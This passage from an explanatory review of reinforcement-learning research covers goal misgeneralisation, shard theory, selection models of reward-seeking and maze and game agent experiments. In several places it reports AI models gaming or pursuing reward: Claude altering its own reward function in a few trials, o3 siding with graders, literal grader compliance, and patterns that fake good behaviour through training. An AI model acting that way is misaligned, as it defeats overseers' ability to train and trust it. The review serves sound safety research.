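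In a final version, the agent saw rewards for both plants and cacti in the monitored half, then met new kinds of plant in the unmonitored half. To make the agent cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. They repeatedly drew ten models and averaged the lowest few predictions. Predictions varied little for familiar objects but more for new ones, so this method lowered the predicted reward mainly for new objects. The table gives the average number of waterings per episode and labels each new plant with the three-digit code that represented it to the agent.

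| Object | One reward model | Average of ten | Lowest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary plants, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.77 |
| New plant 100 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.75 |
| New plant 111 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Much of the fall in watering of plant 100 came from averaging several models, before any deliberate caution, although the figure for one model is imprecise (95% interval 0.81 to 8.02). Moving from the average to the lowest prediction cut watering of this plant by a further 39%, compared with about 12% for ordinary plants in each half of the room. The cautious agent was therefore discounting unfamiliar objects much more than the unmonitored location, and it would have done so even if the new plants had been worth watering.

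The single-model agent often watered plant 100 but never watered some other new plants, a difference that novelty alone does not explain. Ordinary plants had the code 110 and a reward of 1, while cacti had the code 011 and a reward of −1. A weighted sum of the three digits fits both rewards if the weights are 1, 0 and −1. This sum would predict a reward of 1 for plant 100, the same as for an ordinary plant, and −1 for plant 001, which the agent never watered. It would predict 0 for the other three new plants, which the agent watered rarely or never. The real network was more complicated, but the pattern is what one would expect if overlap with rewarded objects determined its reward estimates.

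### Agents that adapt as they go

Some agents receive their past rewards as input, so they can respond to evidence about a new setting while their parameters stay fixed. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a network that received the latest observation, action and reward at each step. It kept its memory across several episodes in one environment, and its memory was reset before the next environment. The network learned how to use this memory through ordinary reinforcement learning over many environments.

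One test used a set of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. A standard rule, UCB1, scores each machine as its average payout plus c√(2 log t / T), where t is the number of pulls so far, T is the number of pulls of that machine and c sets the size of the bonus. With five machines and 100 pulls, the trained network earned 78.7 on average, compared with 78.0 for UCB1 and 74.8 for a greedy rule that always pulled the machine with the best record. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, less than UCB1's 457.6 but more than the greedy rule's 402.8.

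The network had learned to try unfamiliar machines without anyone adding a bonus, but in its training an untried machine paid out half the time on average. If untried machines had rarely paid out, the same method would presumably have taught it to avoid them. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent trained in a similar way on a much wider range of generated tasks, which could adapt within a few attempts to tasks held out from training. A few unrewarded attempts can lead an agent like this to predict that a setting gives no reward, and a few rewarded ones can reverse that prediction.

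Language models can also read about their past rewards, but it is less clear that they use this information. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave models their earlier responses with a numerical score for each, and found that the models' responses improved as more scored examples accumulated. They concluded that the models were optimising the reward. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found a similar improvement, but it persisted when they reversed the scores, randomised them or left them out.

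Researchers tested six models on programming problems, keeping the earlier attempts fixed and changing only their scores. True scores led to better results than reversed scores, random scores and no record at all in 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem (3.9%). This may understate the effect of reward, because ties counted as no effect. However, a separate measurement also suggests that the effect is weak. Showing one model ten earlier programs without scores raised the share of its new programs that repeated one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%. Seeing a program made the model more likely to repeat it, whether or not that program had earned much reward.

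Other work also finds that language models favour familiar options. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that Gemma 2 models choosing between slot machines were greedy and biased towards frequent actions. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improves performance on such problems, but that trained models can give up on an option too early after a few poor results. These experiments mostly used small or mid-range models, so stronger ones may make better use of rewards.

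### Whether agents pursue reward itself

Besides unfamiliar places and objects, an agent could encounter a new way to get the reward signal without doing the task that earned it before. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, considers such a case in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

In one example, a person trains an agent by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the agent to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later, the agent learns that pressing the button itself would produce reward. Pressing it would make the agent more likely to press it again, but only after the first press. Until then, training has strengthened computations about rubbish, and none that favour an action because it brings reward. The agent can therefore know how to get the reward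 and still have no tendency to do so.

Turner doesn't deny that training favours policies that earn a lot of reward, but argues that it equally favours anything that always accompanies reward, like the right-hand wall in the coin example. A capable agent might even avoid the button, because pressing it would change what the agent pursues and leave more rubbish on the floor. Guarantees of optimal behaviour, like the one for Q-learning, do not apply to real agents, because real agents leave many actions untried, much as a person can decline an addictive drug.

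Critics reply that completing the task usually isn't perfectly correlated with reward, because the person at the button will sometimes make mistakes. An agent that chooses whatever the person is likely to reward will then earn slightly more than one that simply tidies up, so training should gradually favour it. The agent doesn't need to have pressed the button itself for this to happen, but some rewards in training must depart from the intended task. If they all match the task exactly, both agents earn the same.

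It also requires the agent to have some representation of reward for training to strengthen. In the linear example from the previous section, suppose an agent trains on ten tasks, each with its own feature, and also has a shared feature that equals 1 whenever the agent predicts a reward. This shared feature has the same role as the coin did among ten room colours. When the score on each task reaches 4, an unpressed button that the agent expects to bring reward would score 3.64, compared with 0 if the agent lacked the shared feature. Turner accepts that a broad range of tasks could strengthen reasoning about reward in this way, but sees no general reason for an agent to start with such reasoning, any more than with thoughts about the colour of the walls.

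Planning agents provide another objection. Suppose an agent has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry it picked, and its model of the world now predicts a reward of 100 for a blueberry in an unexplored maze. If it ranks plans by predicted reward, it will go for the blueberry even if it has never been rewarded for one. But many planners look only a few steps ahead and then rely on a learned estimate of value, which may not yet account for the blueberry's reward. Critics answer that further training will correct the estimate. This is reasonable to expect while the agent keeps learning and exploring, but not once its parameters are frozen.

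The two sides' arguments therefore apply best to different algorithms. Turner's essay is mainly about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. It makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches directly for the plan with the highest expected reward, and suggests that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation while acting is search. The critics' argument about planning is strongest for agents that search on predicted reward. Tabular Q-learning also supports the critics if the agent keeps trying every action, since its estimates must eventually include the button. Their argument about imperfect rewards extends to policy gradients too, where the disagreement is hardest to settle from the algorithm alone.

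Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training may be able to strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner withdrew an earlier claim that such reasoning would be missing early in training, and now considers it more likely than before that models will pursue reward. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not make reward their main goal, citing an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. One reader suggested that OpenAI's o3, perhaps only in certain kinds of coding work, pursues an intermediate goal like "solve the task", which is closer to reward than to what people intended.

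## Many situational drives or one general goal

Turner argues that training doesn't usually make reward itself the agent's goal. Training might instead produce a collection of drives, each tied to the situations in which it earned reward, or a single goal that the agent applies everywhere, including in situations that training never covered. An agent with situational drives might walk past a coin in a red room because nothing there triggers its drive for coins. An agent with one general goal would still have to recognise the coin and find a route to it, but it wouldn't need to have learned the goal separately for red rooms.

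### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people come to value things. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as context-activated influences on decisions. For example, when a person feels rewarded by a friend's smile, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and similar situations bring those thoughts back. Pope and Turner call the resulting influence a shard.

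The theory also covers artificial agents. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, introduces it as a perspective on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. In a neural network, a reward strengthens the computations that were active shortly before it, making them more likely to run on similar inputs. The overview *Shard Theory* compares the simplest shards to reflexes, such as reaching for a bright red disc on seeing one. Such a shard doesn't plan or represent reward.

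A single reward strengthens many computations at once, because many were active before it. Those that had nothing to do with earning the reward, such as a random twitch, gain little over time because they come before punishments as often as rewards. But any feature that the network can detect and that helps predict reward in training should gain some strength. The theory therefore predicts that a simple agent will acquire many partial goals at once, and *Shard Theory* contrasts this with the view that an agent ends up with one goal picked at random from those that fit its training. In the linear coin agent, for example, the features for the coin and the wall gained weight together when the coin always lay against the right-hand wall.

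Shards can also widen and combine. In one example from the overview, a baby that has learned to reach for a nearby lollipop happens to cry until someone brings one within reach. The reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching, so the baby now has a longer routine that starts in more situations, even when no lollipop is in view. An agent could similarly learn to open a door that reveals a coin. With enough of these additions, a shard could respond to a wide range of inputs and draw on a detailed model of the world.

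Large shards may favour different actions, and the theory describes the process that settles these conflicts as bidding or negotiation. Each active shard adds support to plans like those that led to its past rewards, and the agent follows the plan with the most support. A person who alternates between avoiding bars and drinking heavily might have several shards that together keep them away from alcohol and one that takes over once a drink is in sight. The person's apparent goal changes with context, even though they have not learned or forgotten anything in between.

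Sophisticated shards could affect later training. The overview gives the example of a person who turns down a place at a top-ranked law school because they fear its environment would reward and strengthen their selfishness. An agent that could predict the effects of its own training might avoid some rewards for a similar reason. This requires far more foresight than a reflex, and the theory doesn't specify how much training an agent would need to get from reflexes to such foresight.

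### What counts as context for a drive

In shard theory, a shard's context consists of the inputs that its circuit receives from the rest of the network. Two rooms that look different to a person are the same context for a shard if they produce the same inputs to it. In a contextual Markov decision process, by contrast, context means features of the setting itself, such as the colour of the walls.

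Whether a shard activates in a red room depends on where in the network it gets its input. A shard that relies on a detector for coins of any kind in any surroundings will be unaffected by the red walls, but one that relies on a detector for yellow patches on green will not activate. Both circuits would work equally well in green rooms. A shard might also respond to a prediction, so an agent with a model of the world could start towards a coin it expects to find behind a door.

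A shard can respond only to features that the network detects. Shards may share detectors or each have their own. An agent with shared detectors should generalise more evenly, because an improvement in how the network recognises coins would affect every shard that responds to them. With separate detectors, the agent could recognise a coin for one purpose and miss it for another.

When several shards settle on a common rule of behaviour, the rule has to satisfy each shard only in the contexts where that shard is active. *Shard Theory* describes behaviour where no shard is active as completely undetermined. This resembles the problem of training-compatible goals, in which rewards for visited states place few limits on the rewards for unvisited ones.

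### The case for one general goal

Some AI safety writers expect capable agents to have a single fixed goal that all their knowledge and skills serve. They call such an agent a wrapper-mind, because the goal wraps around everything else. Their main argument concerns competence at unfamiliar tasks. A drive that depends on familiar inputs gives no guidance when those inputs are absent. To do well at unfamiliar tasks, an agent has to make new plans and choose between them by ranking their outcomes, including outcomes it has never met. So training that rewards success on a wide range of new problems should favour agents whose goals also apply to unfamiliar outcomes.

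Context-dependent preferences can also waste reward. Suppose an agent prefers coins to keys in green rooms and keys to coins in red ones, and will give up 0.1 reward to swap one for the other. If it walks from green to red and back, swapping each time, it loses 0.2 and ends up with what it had at the start. An agent with one stable ranking would have kept the 0.2. If training episodes include many such trips, the lost reward creates training pressure against the inconsistency.

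Defenders of shard theory can reply that the ability to plan is separate from the goal a plan serves. The same route-finding circuit can take an agent to a coin or a key, depending on which drive is active. A language model that solves an unfamiliar programming problem can get its target from the user's request, without having a goal of its own that covers all problems. Competence on new tasks therefore requires a target in each one, but the target could differ from task to task.

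The argument from waste also applies only to losses that occur in training. An agent that never moves between rooms during an episode loses nothing by ranking objects differently in each room. And if keys really are worth more in red rooms, giving something up to swap objects is sensible.

The two positions get closer as shards become broader. According to *Shard Theory*, if shards negotiated perfectly, the agent would behave roughly as though it were maximising a blend of their aims. The overview presents shards as the form that a utility function (a ranking of all possible outcomes) takes in an agent too small to store the whole ranking. A believer in wrapper-minds might accept this and argue that enough training on varied tasks brings agents most of the way to perfect negotiation. The remaining disagreement is about how much context-dependence is left after ordinary training.

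The competence argument has another gap, which matters more for prediction. Even if a capable agent must have some goal in a red room, the argument doesn't identify which goal. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" are both defined in rooms of every colour, so an agent could have a general goal and still pursue the wrong thing.

### Whether shard theory can be tested

Critics complain that shard theory is too vague to be proved wrong. Readers of the original proposal asked how many neurons a shard contains, whether that number changes during training and whether a neuron can move from one shard to another. The theory did not cover these questions, and several readers asked for a mathematical version. Critics also said that its sound claims had already appeared in research on the brain and on minds made of many parts, and that its new names made the earlier work harder to find.

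This vagueness makes the theory hard to test. If an agent seeks coins in a red room, a defender can conclude that its coin shard was broad, and if it doesn't, that the shard was narrow. The theory can be shown to be wrong only if someone specifies the shard's inputs before the test. Researchers could do this by finding the shard's circuit in the network, predicting which rooms will activate it, and then checking behaviour in those rooms. They could also disable the circuit for the wall and see whether the agent still seeks the coin, as it should if the two drives are separate. Turner and others later did similar experiments on a network trained to solve mazes.

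*Shard Theory* acknowledges these weaknesses and describes the theory as a research programme that will probably not work out. By the paper's own account, the theory can't neatly explain how people get better over their lives at working out which of their past actions were mistakes. The programme aims to predict an agent's learned values from its schedule of rewards.

### Selection among patterns

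More recent work treats drives and general goals as competitors. The behavioural selection model concerns which of an agent's internal patterns gain influence over its actions as training continues. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes the model's definitions. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside the system that affects what the system does, and particular contexts may activate it. Its influence is how different the system's actions would be without that pattern.

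A cognitive pattern can be a circuit that grabs rubbish when it comes into view or a habit of working out what a grader wants. The model can therefore be used to compare a shard with a general goal without assuming that agents are made of either. Patterns should gain influence if they go with high reward and lose it if they go with low reward.

Suppose a pattern produces 10% of an agent's attempts, and these receive an average reward of 0.8 while the others receive 0.5, giving an overall average of 0.53. If training scaled each group's share of attempts in proportion to its average reward, the pattern's share would rise to 0.08/0.53, or about 15%. Repeating the step would raise it further for as long as the difference in reward lasted. Biologists use equations of this form, known as replicator dynamics, to describe how a type spreads through a population when it reproduces faster than average.

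Real training is more complicated because the rewards also change. An agent gets better at whatever it practises, so a pattern that starts at a disadvantage may catch up. The pattern may also gain from rewards in other environments. *Physics of RL* includes both effects.

### Why varied training can favour a general strategy

*Physics of RL*, a post by Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, divides an agent's attempts in each environment into those that involve reward-seeking and those that don't. For one environment, let p be the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking (the propensity). Let s be the average reward of those attempts and l the average reward of the others. Meinke calls s and l conditional skills, and calls l the local skill because it rests on habits that may work only in that environment. The expected reward is

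J = p s + (1 − p) l

Each of the three quantities lies between 0 and 1, so the model writes them as p = σ(z), s = σ(x) and l = σ(y), where σ is the S-shaped function from the coin example. Moving z, x and y in the directions that raise J gives equations of this kind:

dz/dt = p(1 − p)(s − l)

dx/dt = a p s(1 − s)

dy/dt = b (1 − p) l(1 − l)

In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common when it earns more than the alternative, that is, when the skill gap s − l is positive. In the other two, each skill improves with practice, in proportion to how often the agent uses it, and improvement slows as the skill nears its maximum. The constants a and b, the learnabilities of the two skills, measure how fast the skills improve relative to the propensity.

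Suppose the agent starts with p = 0.01, s = 0.6 and l = 0.4, and a and b are both 1. Reward-seeking earns more, but the agent rarely tries it. At the start, z rises at a rate of 0.002 and y at 0.24, which is 120 times as fast. The local skill reaches 0.6 after about 3.3 units of time, while p is still about 0.01. From then on, the gap favours the local skill, and reward-seeking declines.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out ahead of the local skill and the local skill is slow to catch up, or if the two start level and reward-seeking improves faster.

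Adding environments changes the result because learning in one transfers to the others. In the simplest version, the agent trains on N equally similar environments, and an update in one has c times its normal effect in each of the others. Every environment then receives 1 + (N − 1)c times the update it would get alone. The value of c can differ for the propensity and the two skills. If the habit of reasoning about reward transfers fully (c = 1) and local skills don't transfer (c = 0), with 100 environments z rises at a rate of 0.2 in the example above, nearly as fast as y.

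The same example gives a rough estimate of how much variety reward-seeking needs to take off. With the reward-seeking skill still at 0.6, p grows at a rate of about N(s − l)p² while it is small, so 1/p falls at a rate of about N(s − l). The skill gap, s − l, shrinks from 0.2 to zero over about 3.3 units of time, so 1/p falls by about N/3. Reward-seeking takes off only if this fall is at least as large as the starting value of 1/p, so N must be at least about 3 divided by the starting p. That is about 300 environments for a starting probability of 1%, and 3,000 for 0.1%.

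Meinke's own simulations gave a similar relationship between the starting probability of reward-seeking and the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the relationship was close to a straight line. This also held in a less uniform version, where environments were points in a space, transfer weakened with distance, and starting skills and propensities varied at random. Those simulations covered up to 10,000 environments. Meinke adjusted the scale of each space to bring the results into a convenient range, so the slopes of the lines are more informative than the numbers of environments.

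A greater variety of environments helps reward-seeking only under some conditions. If local skills transferred as well as the propensity, adding environments would speed up both and leave the balance between them unchanged. If the reward-seeking skill transfers about as well as the propensity, and local skills transfer less, more environments help reward-seeking only when it already has a skill advantage or learns very quickly.

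### Objections to the selection model

The equations would apply equally to reward-seeking and to any other strategy that works in many environments, such as checking one's work or doing what the user asked. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also generalises widely and isn't reward-seeking. The model therefore supports the broader conclusion that varied training favours general strategies over local ones. To conclude that reward-seeking in particular will prevail, one has to show that it gets more reward than other general strategies or that the agent starts out more inclined to use it.

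Reward-seeking might earn more if the grader makes mistakes, as Turner's critics point out. Meinke argues that it always does well in training, as long as the model is intelligent enough, can infer what earns reward, and is not penalised for the extra reasoning, but longer reasoning often is penalised. The reader who mentioned arithmetic also suggested that the model account for the resources each skill requires. If one reward-seeking skill replaced hundreds of local ones, it would require fewer resources and should win from almost any starting point. If reward-seeking instead relied on local skills in every environment, the agent would have to learn those skills anyway, and reasoning about reward would take additional resources.

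The model keeps the two skills separate. Meinke suggests that a better version would let reward-seeking benefit from local skills, but not the reverse. For example, an agent that has learned to write good code can use that ability to please a grader. This would make reward-seeking easier to reach than in the simulations.

Learnability is the least certain of the model's quantities. Explicit reasoning about reward might lead an agent to try better strategies and to apply what it learns in one environment to others. But one reader who welcomed the idea thought it quite plausible that context-specific drives would make the best strategies in each context easier to notice and learn. In that case, training would favour something closer to a collection of shards.

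The post also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and simply adds together the transfers from different environments. Meinke accepts that these assumptions are unrealistic and proposes testing them on language models with known properties. Researchers would fine-tune a model so that reasoning about reward gave it a measured advantage on certain tasks. They would then train it on those tasks one at a time and in groups, to see whether reward-seeking could become dominant from a lower starting probability when there were more tasks.

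Apollo Research's trait selection decomposition, which Teun van der Weij, Meinke and colleagues published in December 2026, quantitatively describes the training pressures that change how often a model shows a trait, which researchers can measure. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified the framework on several training pipelines and models. Most arguments about why traits spread had been qualitative, and a shared measure lets both sides check their claims. It could also help developers act on the cause of an unwanted trait.

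The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, even when total compute stays the same. This may be because strategies that work in only one environment get less practice as the number of environments grows. If 100,000 training attempts are spread evenly over ten environments, such a strategy gets at most 10,000 attempts' worth of practice. With 1,000 environments it gets at most 100, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be practised in all 100,000.

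Evidence from large models is mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of o3 from later in training sided more with their grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 but did not find the effect.

### How the starting point affects the outcome

Reward can't separate two patterns that earn the same amount. Training doesn't leave their proportions unchanged, however, because a pattern that the agent uses more often also receives more updates. Geodesic's toy model shows this with an agent that chooses among three actions. If action i has probability πᵢ and reward rᵢ, and r̄ is the average reward, the strength of the action changes in proportion to

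πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Suppose one good action has a probability of 60%, another good action 10%, and a bad action 30%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.7, so each good action beats it by 0.3. The common good action gains 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 in strength, and the rare one gains 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Geodesic proved that when two actions are equally good and better than the rest, the ratio between their probabilities keeps growing in favour of whichever was more likely at the start.

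The rare good action can become less likely even though it always earns full reward. Probabilities must add up to 1, so an action's probability falls if its strength grows by less than the probability-weighted average. In this example, the rare action's strength grows by 0.03 while the weighted average change is 0.048, so the rare action becomes slightly less likely even as the bad action's probability falls sharply.

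*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar result for language models that train on problems with checkable answers. A solution becomes more likely only if its advantage exceeds a threshold, so a correct method that is difficult and specific to one field may become less likely as the model shifts to methods that are easier to apply. The paper calls this effect "expression pruning". This is another reason to expect general strategies to displace local ones, even when they earn no more reward.

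Chance matters too, because training uses a limited number of attempts for each update. Geodesic simulated agents that were initially equally likely to take either of two equally good actions. In some runs the agent ended up mostly choosing one action, and in other runs the other, depending on which happened to come up early. Larger batches of attempts and smaller updates reduced this variation.

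A favourable starting point can also delay a bad outcome without preventing it. In another of Geodesic's examples, an agent can do a task faithfully, which succeeds 80% of the time, or use a trick that always gets full reward. The agent learns the trick if the two are equally likely at the start, but if the trick starts out rare, it first learns to do the task faithfully. Once it does so almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8, so faithful attempts have almost no advantage, while the trick still earns 0.2 more than average. With enough further training, the agent switches to the trick. In simulations with small batches, some agents found the trick early by luck, even from starting points that were safe on average.

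The example most relevant to goals gives the agent three patterns of reasoning. One usually fails at the task. The other two succeed equally often in training, but only one of them also does the task in new situations. Geodesic ran the model from several starting mixtures of these patterns, and the runs looked identical throughout training because the two successful patterns produced the same behaviour. In new situations, only the run that began with more of the pattern that generalises did well. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the training scores.

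This result depends on the two patterns producing identical behaviour in training. If the bad pattern occasionally led to visibly bad behaviour, it would receive slightly less reward and tend to weaken. Geodesic suggests this might help explain why researchers have struggled to get models to fake good behaviour successfully throughout training. As evidence that the main effect can occur in language models, it cites Barzdukas and colleagues, who used supervised fine-tuning to give models a known mixture of patterns and then saw similar dynamics under reinforcement learning. Those mixtures were artificial, and ordinary training may not produce such cleanly separate patterns.

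### Training on alternating objectives

In the cases so far, the objective has stayed the same throughout training, but developers of language models often alternate between objectives, for instance by switching between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, or between reward functions. The result should depend on whether the agent can tell the objectives apart and whether one strategy can serve them all.

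The linear coin agent shows what happens when an agent can tell green rooms from red ones but no single strategy works in both. Suppose training rewards approaching the coin in green rooms until the score there reaches 4, then punishes approaching it in red rooms until the score there reaches −4, and then repeats the cycle. The coin, green and red features are equally strong, and all weights start at zero.

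| After training in | Coin weight | Green weight | Red weight | Approach in green | Approach in red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green rooms | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Red rooms | −1 | 2 | −3 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Green rooms again | 0.5 | 3.5 | −3 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Red rooms again | −0.25 | 3.5 | −3.75 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The first switch cuts the probability of approach in green rooms from 0.98 to 0.73. Later switches do less damage, because the agent comes to rely on the colours and the coin's own weight shrinks towards zero. In the end, its behaviour depends on colour, close to the pure conditionalisation produced by training in both kinds of room together.

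If the agent saw the rooms in indistinguishable shades of grey, it couldn't separate the two objectives. Each phase of training would then overwrite the previous one, and the agent's behaviour would depend on the most recent phase. If both phases rewarded the same behaviour, neither would overwrite the other, and the coin's weight would keep its gains from both.

The speed of switching may also matter. Researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sets of regression problems that changed over time. Some networks kept revising memorised solutions to fit the latest problems, while others learned a general method that also worked on past and future ones. The more slowly the problems changed, the more likely a network was to keep revising. When problems change quickly, a narrow solution presumably stops working before it has been of much use.

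In a large network, whether a model has separate strategies or one general strategy can depend partly on how we describe it. For example, a model that behaves well until a certain phrase appears in its instructions, and badly afterwards, might have two policies with a switch between them, or one persistent goal that involves waiting for the phrase. Its behaviour could be the same in both cases. Probing its internal activity before the phrase appears might help distinguish the two, since only a model with the persistent goal would need to represent the bad behaviour in advance.

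Even reward-seeking, which *Physics of RL* treats as a general strategy, could become tied to certain contexts in this way. *Puria's Shortform* (2026) argues that models now tend to follow automated graders literally, with little regard for the task's purpose, and that this habit carries over only partly to work that people judge. This separation depends on the model distinguishing the two situations. Puria describes a case where developers remove general knowledge about graders from a model's training data, hoping to make the model pursue its score less. If literal compliance still earned high reward, training would keep reinforcing it, but the model would be less likely to associate it with automated graders specifically, so the habit might spread to work for people. Puria doesn't consider this the most likely result, and would still support removing knowledge of specific training environments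 and tests.

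## Experiments with game and maze agents trained on one task

Experiments on what agents pursue outside their training began with small networks playing simple games. Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning, in work first released in 2021 and published at a conference in 2022. Shah and colleagues added further cases in 2022. Later researchers examined the internals of one of the networks and tested remedies, and Brown and Young trained maze agents on one goal after another. Most of the early experiments were designed to produce the failure, so they give little idea of how common it is, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge about their own.

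### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points, for reaching it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

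An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its raw success rate can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude rule that cycled between moving right, jumping right and dropping right. The small difference may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the agent.

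Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score. But Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. The original 100,000 levels varied in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end.

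### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Letting the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training made this mistake less common, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

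In a second maze task, the rewarded object, a yellow diagonal line, appeared in random places, so the agent could not find it by learning a fixed location. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where it had to pass through the red line to get there. The rewarded object had always been both yellow and a diagonal line in training, so the preference for colour over shape came from the network and its training method.

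The third task had keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while collecting a key earned nothing by itself. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

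Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid where they received a reward of 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught them. Shields gave no reward, but they destroyed monsters on contact. One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and was then tested for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, these agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though less than if they had valued shields above apples everywhere. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes. The designers wanted shield collecting to depend on context, but the agents trained on short episodes had not learned to stop when the context changed.

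### Different goals in the actor and the critic

PPO trains a policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates future reward to guide the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

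They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor following that estimate would have stopped there or come back, but the actor continued through the wall in all 114 runs that reached it. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Both goals led to the same behaviour in every training level.

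An agent's value estimates therefore do not reliably predict what its policy will pursue. This limits their use as evidence of whether an agent discounts an unfamiliar reward, because the critic's estimate for a coin in a new place, whether low or high, does not establish whether the actor will go to it.

### Following a bad guide

The clearest case of an agent failing to use reward information comes from a three-dimensional world with coloured spheres. The agent had to visit the spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one, and its observations included its past rewards. In training, the world sometimes contained an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow this bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared.

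Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still navigated around obstacles well, but it followed the anti-expert, collected repeated negative rewards and scored far worse than a random agent. Nobody had designed this agent to misgeneralise, so it is better evidence than CoinRun that the problem can arise unintentionally.

The agent had all the information it needed to notice the mistake. An ideal agent would have followed the bot to the first wrong sphere, seen the penalty and started exploring. But in training, the bot was always right when it was present, so the agent had no chance to learn to stop following it after a penalty. The slot-machine agents in *RL²* did learn to use past rewards, because these were their only guide to what to do next in training. Access to reward at test time seems to help only if it was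 useful in a similar way during training. The agent's original developers suggested training with a wider range of bots, so that it learns when to follow one.

This experiment can't show whether the network ignored the penalties altogether or detected them without changing its behaviour. But it counts against the idea that an agent trained by reward will automatically pursue reward that it can observe.

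### Inside a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which had 3.5 million parameters and was trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 new mazes where the cheese was outside this region and the route to it split from the route to the top-right corner at a square they called the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

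Three distances helped to predict whether it would:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The network was more likely to reach the cheese when these distances were short. A statistical model using all three predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The model made a little over a third fewer errors than that guess, but it left much of the network's behaviour unexplained.

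Distance from the corner mattered most: leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two distances reduced it by less than one percentage point. Mini and colleagues nevertheless emphasised the straight-line distance from the decision square. An efficient route planner would ignore this distance, because the agent can't walk through walls, so they concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is weak. Across 13 networks trained with regions of different sizes, the other two distances always had the same effect, but the straight-line distance had no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in one.

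The network pursued cheese less strongly the further the cheese was from its usual place in the corner. This is the closest these experiments come to showing an agent discount an unfamiliar reward. However, the agent also tended to head for the corner, and going to distant cheese took it away from there. The study doesn't separate the effect of this tendency from that of the cheese's unfamiliar location.

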